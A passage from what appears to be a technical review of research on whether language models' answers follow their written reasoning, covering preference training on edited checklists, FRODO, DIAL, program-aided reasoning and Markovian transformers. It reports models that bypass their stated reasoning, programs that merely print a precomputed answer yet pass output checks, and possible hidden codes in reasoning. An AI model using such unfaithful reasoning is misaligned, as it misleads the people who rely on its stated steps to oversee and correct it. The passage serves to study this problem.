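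When nobody edited anything, stronger prompts lowered average accuracy from 59 to 51 per cent on AVeriTeC and from 49 to 42 per cent on TabFact, but barely changed it on the other two tasks. On AVeriTeC, Qwen-3 32B gained the most in following, but its accuracy fell from 72 to 58 per cent. It agreed with its own checklist about as often as before, so the loss probably came from worse checklists.

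### Training on compliant and stubborn answers

Somov and colleagues also trained the two 8B models with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that teaches a model to prefer one of two answers. Each training prompt contained an edited structure. The preferred answer followed the edit, and the rejected answer, which they call "stubborn", kept the original decision. For the CRUXEval trace with y = 7, the preferred answer would be 14 and the stubborn one 8.

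The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(β log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − β log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)]).

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, π is the model in training and π_ref is the model before training. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which they set to 0.1, controls how far π may move from π_ref. Before training the two terms are equal, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training changes the odds of 14 against 8 from 1:4 to 4:1, the loss falls to about 0.56.

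The table shows F_ID → F_Strong before and after training, with the follow rate in brackets.

| Model and task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, RiceChem | 0.63 → 0.52 (83%) | 0.86 → 0.73 (85%) |
| Qwen-3 8B, AVeriTeC | 0.72 → 0.31 (43%) | 0.93 → 0.29 (31%) |
| Qwen-3 8B, TabFact | 0.28 → 0.19 (68%) | 0.33 → 0.26 (79%) |
| Qwen-3 8B, CRUXEval | 0.55 → 0.30 (55%) | 0.60 → 0.37 (62%) |
| Llama-3.1 8B, RiceChem | 0.35 → 0.27 (77%) | 0.31 → 0.29 (94%) |
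| Llama-3.1 8B, AVeriTeC | 0.51 → 0.26 (51%) | 0.50 → 0.29 (58%) |
| Llama-3.1 8B, TabFact | 0.20 → 0.17 (85%) | 0.22 → 0.18 (82%) |
| Llama-3.1 8B, CRUXEval | 0.32 → 0.22 (69%) | 0.41 → 0.34 (83%) |

Qwen-3 8B's F_Strong on RiceChem rose from 0.52 to 0.73, which Somov and colleagues present as a success. Most of that gain came from a rise in F_ID, which alone would have brought F_Strong to 0.71 at the old follow rate. The model mostly learned to give a grade that matches its ticks, and its accuracy stayed at 30 per cent.

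Llama-3.1 8B shows the reverse on the same task. Its F_Strong hardly changed, but its follow rate rose from 77 to 94 per cent. It still rarely gives a grade that matches its own checklist, but when it does, it now nearly always follows the edit.

On AVeriTeC, Qwen-3 8B's accuracy rose from 63 to 92 per cent while its follow rate fell, which is odd for training that rewards following the checklist. The model may have learned the verdicts themselves. When a training prompt contains a corrected checklist, the preferred answer is the true verdict on a claim the model had got wrong. Somov and colleagues don't say whether they tested the models on different cases from those used in training. If some cases were the same, the model could have memorised the right verdict and given it whatever the checklist implied. The same doubt applies to TabFact, where Qwen's accuracy rose from 46 to 79 per cent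 and Llama's from 46 to 76.

The follow rate rose in six of the eight combinations, but some of the changes are small. Llama's F_Strong on CRUXEval is also unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.14 over three training runs, mainly because the model often broke the output format.

### Training a model to follow reasoning it knows is wrong

Paul and colleagues, who swapped reasoning between similar questions to measure its effect, also developed a training method called FRODO. It uses two small models, one to write the reasoning and one to answer. For each training question, GPT-3 supplied correct reasoning, as well as reasoning that was irrelevant or led to a different answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the reasoning model to prefer the correct version.

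The answerer learns from three losses:

- L_LM = −log P(y_w | x, r_w)
- L_counter = −log P(y_l | x, r_l)
- L_PREF = max(0, m − [h(x, r_w, y_w) − h(x, r_l, y_w)])

Here x is the question, r_w and y_w are the correct reasoning and answer, and r_l and y_l are the counterfactual reasoning and the wrong answer it leads to. L_LM is ordinary training on correct answers. L_counter trains the model to give the wrong answer when the reasoning supports it. If the question is whether Poseidon is similar to Vulcan, and the reasoning describes two gods of the sea, the answerer should say yes. L_PREF makes the model's score h for the correct answer higher with the correct reasoning than with the counterfactual reasoning, by at least a margin m of 1. (The published formula has a plus sign where this one has a minus, which would reward the opposite of what Paul and colleagues describe.)

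On four sets of questions, FRODO was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than standard fine-tuning or training on another model's reasoning. Robustness, measured by whether answers change when the reasoning does, improved by 4.5 per cent. Accuracy on unfamiliar test sets rose by 2.6 per cent. Teaching a model to give wrong answers under wrong reasoning therefore didn't make it less accurate under correct reasoning. But the answering model still sees the question, so FRODO discourages it from bypassing the reasoning but doesn't prevent it from doing so.

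### An adjustable degree of compliance

Preference training gives a model one fixed tendency to comply. *DIAL* (2026) describes a way to adjust how strongly a model follows an instruction such as "Keep it short". It starts from two sets of probabilities for the next word, one computed with the instruction in the prompt (π_prompted) and one without it (π_base), and combines them:

π_α ∝ π_base^(1−α) × π_prompted^α.

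Suppose only two words are possible, and the instruction raises the probability of the first from 20 to 50 per cent. An α of 1 leaves it at 50 per cent, as in ordinary prompting. An α of 0.5 gives 33 per cent, and an α of 2 gives 80 per cent. With α above 2, the text starts to become incoherent.

Computing both sets of probabilities roughly doubles the work for every word. The researchers therefore trained a small add-on network to imitate the combined probabilities by adjusting the model's activations. The user sets α. For a model with 9 billion parameters, the add-on has about 21 million and slows the model by at most 4 per cent. The model expressed a persona such as "Be humorous" more strongly as α rose. Combining the add-on with a prompt also made the model better at following instructions that a program can check, such as a required format.

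These tests concern style, personas and formats, not checklists, but the same formula could amplify the difference between a model's decisions with and without a checklist. That might help a model that behaves like the averaging grader, whose mark moves in the right direction but not far enough. It wouldn't help a model that can't count the ticks, and it would also amplify any influence of the checklist's tone or length.

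### Letting a program produce the answer

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) splits a task into two stages. A language model translates the question into a program with comments in plain English. An interpreter or other solver then runs the program to get the answer, so the code always determines the answer.

Lyu and colleagues don't claim that the translation stage is interpretable. In one of their examples, the language model is asked whether a pear would sink in water. It states the densities of both, then writes a program that compares them. The comparison is exact, but the densities come from the model. If the model already leaned towards "no", it could supply a density for the pear that gives that answer, and the program would look the same.

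Correcting the reasoning also requires editing the right part of it. The solver runs only the code, so a doctor who corrected a comment would not change the result. The comments break the problem into smaller questions and explain the steps for readers like her, but in the main experiments nothing ensures that they match the code.

This design improved accuracy over ordinary free-form reasoning on 9 of 10 benchmarks, with relative gains of 6.3 per cent in maths, 3.4 in planning, 5.5 in questions that combine several facts and 21.4 in working out family relationships. But in Somov and colleagues' tool experiment, a program lowered accuracy on three of four tasks. Much depends on whether it is harder to write the program or to work out the answer from it. School maths problems are fairly easy to write as code, and the models of 2023 often made arithmetic mistakes, whereas in TabFact the hard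 part is writing the query.

*Logic-LM* (2023) uses a similar design for logic problems and describes the reasoning as guaranteed to be faithful if the model has formulated the problem correctly. The answer follows from the formulation even if the formulation is wrong, but then it answers a different problem.

Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues (2024) argue in *FLARE* that external solvers require models that are good at code, and that these solvers handle ambiguous questions badly. In their system, the language model writes a logic program and then simulates running it instead of passing it to a solver. This achieved the best results at the time on 7 of 9 reasoning benchmarks, but it doesn't guarantee that the model follows the program. They therefore measured how closely the simulated run matched the program, and found that the relations in the two overlapped 8.6 per cent more in successful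 attempts than in failed ones. This is a correlation, and easier questions could produce both closer simulation and better answers.

### Programs that only repeat an answer

Reasoning models may write thousands of words before they write the program, which gives them room to solve the problem first. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three open reasoning models to write such programs. The tasks were scheduling meetings, planning visits to friends in different places, solving logic puzzles and rearranging blocks. The prompt told the models to leave the solving to the program.

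The written reasoning tried out or ruled out possible solutions anyway in 85 per cent of cases, and reached a complete answer in 77 per cent. Most programs then computed the answer from scratch, but 163 of the 1,791 that ran, or 9 per cent, took some or all of it from the reasoning.

| What the program does | Programs | Correct when the reasoning's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prints the answer from the reasoning | 47 | 0 of 19 |
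| Computes an answer, with some decisions copied from the reasoning | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Searches in an order chosen to return the reasoning's answer | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Searches independently | 1,628 | 32% of 84 |

A program that only prints an answer still meets the formal guarantee, because editing the printed text changes the output. But it doesn't show why the answer is right, and it carries over every mistake in the reasoning. Checking the output doesn't detect such programs, since all 26 that printed a correct answer passed the test.

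GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote 40 of the 47 programs that printed an answer, and all 40 were Python programs for planning visits. Another language model classified the programs. Its labels matched the reference labels in 57 of 60 cases, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain.

Amonkar and colleagues also tried telling models not to solve the problem in their reasoning, using two different warnings. Each warning reduced the share of the reasoning spent on solving by about a quarter and left accuracy unchanged. In the visit-planning task, GPT-OSS almost stopped writing programs that printed a ready-made answer, but its programs still often fixed the order of visits in advance. The number of its programs that copied some decisions from the reasoning rose from 11 to 15 under one warning and fell to 7 under the other.

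Hiding the values reduced solving far more than the warnings did. On the two scheduling tasks, the researchers replaced names, times and places with placeholders such as Person1 and T1, and gave the real values only to the program when it ran. This cut the text spent on solving by 97 per cent, compared with 32 and 18 per cent for the warnings on the same problems. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, which could be due to chance. However, one of the two models wrote 54 per cent more text, much of it apparently about values it couldn't see.

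Placeholders work because the structure of a scheduling problem stays the same whatever the times are. A student's essay can't be replaced this way because the ticks depend on what it says. With a checklist, the step after the ticks are made must instead work without access to the essay. If the teacher edits the ticks in a form, ordinary software can add them up, so the model can't miscopy them, which Gemma-2 2B often did in the tool experiment.

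### Hiding the question from the model that answers

A program can make the decision only if someone can write the aggregation rule. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps the reasoning in ordinary prose. A model reads the question and writes its reasoning, up to a fixed number of tokens. The same model then predicts the answer from that reasoning alone, without seeing the question.

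Training rewards reasoning that makes the right answer likely:

R = ln π(answer | reasoning) − ln π′(answer | reasoning′).

The second term comes from an untrained copy of the model that writes its own reasoning. If the right answer has a probability of 0.8 given the trained model's reasoning and 0.2 given the copy's, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.4. A penalty keeps the reasoning close to what the original model would write, which discourages secret codes.

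Viteri and colleagues trained a second version that could still see the question when it answered. They then damaged both versions' reasoning in five ways, such as deleting tokens or replacing characters. The last column shows how many more points of accuracy the version that could not see the question lost.

| Task | Before training | Question hidden | Question visible | Extra loss from damage |
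|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.3 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% | 25.0 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% | 4.4 |
| Short maths problems (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% | 11.2 |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | −1.5 |

Hiding the question lowers scores by 3.6 points on average, but by 13 on MMLU. On GSM8K, the constraint itself may lower the score by less than the table suggests, since a variant of the training that also hid the question reached 62.2 per cent. The scores before training are a poor baseline because, on MMLU, the untrained model did worse than guessing among four options.

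This design guarantees full mediation, so damaged reasoning should do more harm when the question is hidden, and it usually does. In the addition task, however, replacing a fifth of the characters in the reasoning eliminated about half of the correct answers whether or not the question was hidden. The model that could see the fifteen numbers presumably still needed its written steps to add them.

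Viteri and colleagues stress that the reasoning only has to be sufficient for the answer. The model could still work out the answer while reading the question and then write a justification that leads to it. They argue against a hidden code by showing that other models, including the old and small GPT-2, also benefit from the trained reasoning. This makes a hidden code unlikely, but it doesn't show that the answer came from the steps, because GPT-2 would benefit just as much from reasoning that simply stated the answer in plain words.

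### When the structure carries more than it states

Concept bottleneck models apply the same idea to other kinds of neural network, such as image classifiers. One part of the network estimates a set of named concepts, for example whether an X-ray shows a bone spur. A second part makes the diagnosis from those estimates alone. A doctor can correct an estimate, and the second part must then use the corrected value.

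The estimates can still carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, a problem known as leakage. Suppose the network puts the probability of a bone spur at 0.91 for one group of patients and 0.94 for another. Both values mean that there is probably a bone spur, but the second part can learn to use the difference to tell the groups apart. If the doctor sets the value to 0, she also removes that extra signal, and the diagnosis may change for a reason unrelated to bone spurs. Rounding every estimate to 0 or 1 prevents this kind of leakage, but it can reduce accuracy, especially when the named concepts leave out something that matters.

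Even plain ticks can convey a model's overall impression of an essay, because the model can tick boxes to match it. Eight true/false items allow 256 combinations, and only two are needed to signal pass or fail. Prose leaves even more room, since a single sentence can state the verdict.

To find out whether a model's ticks reflect the criteria, a researcher has to change the input, because editing the checklist can't reveal this. They could remove the only sentence in an essay that satisfies one item, then have the model fill in the checklist again. If the ticks reflect the criteria, only that item's tick should change.
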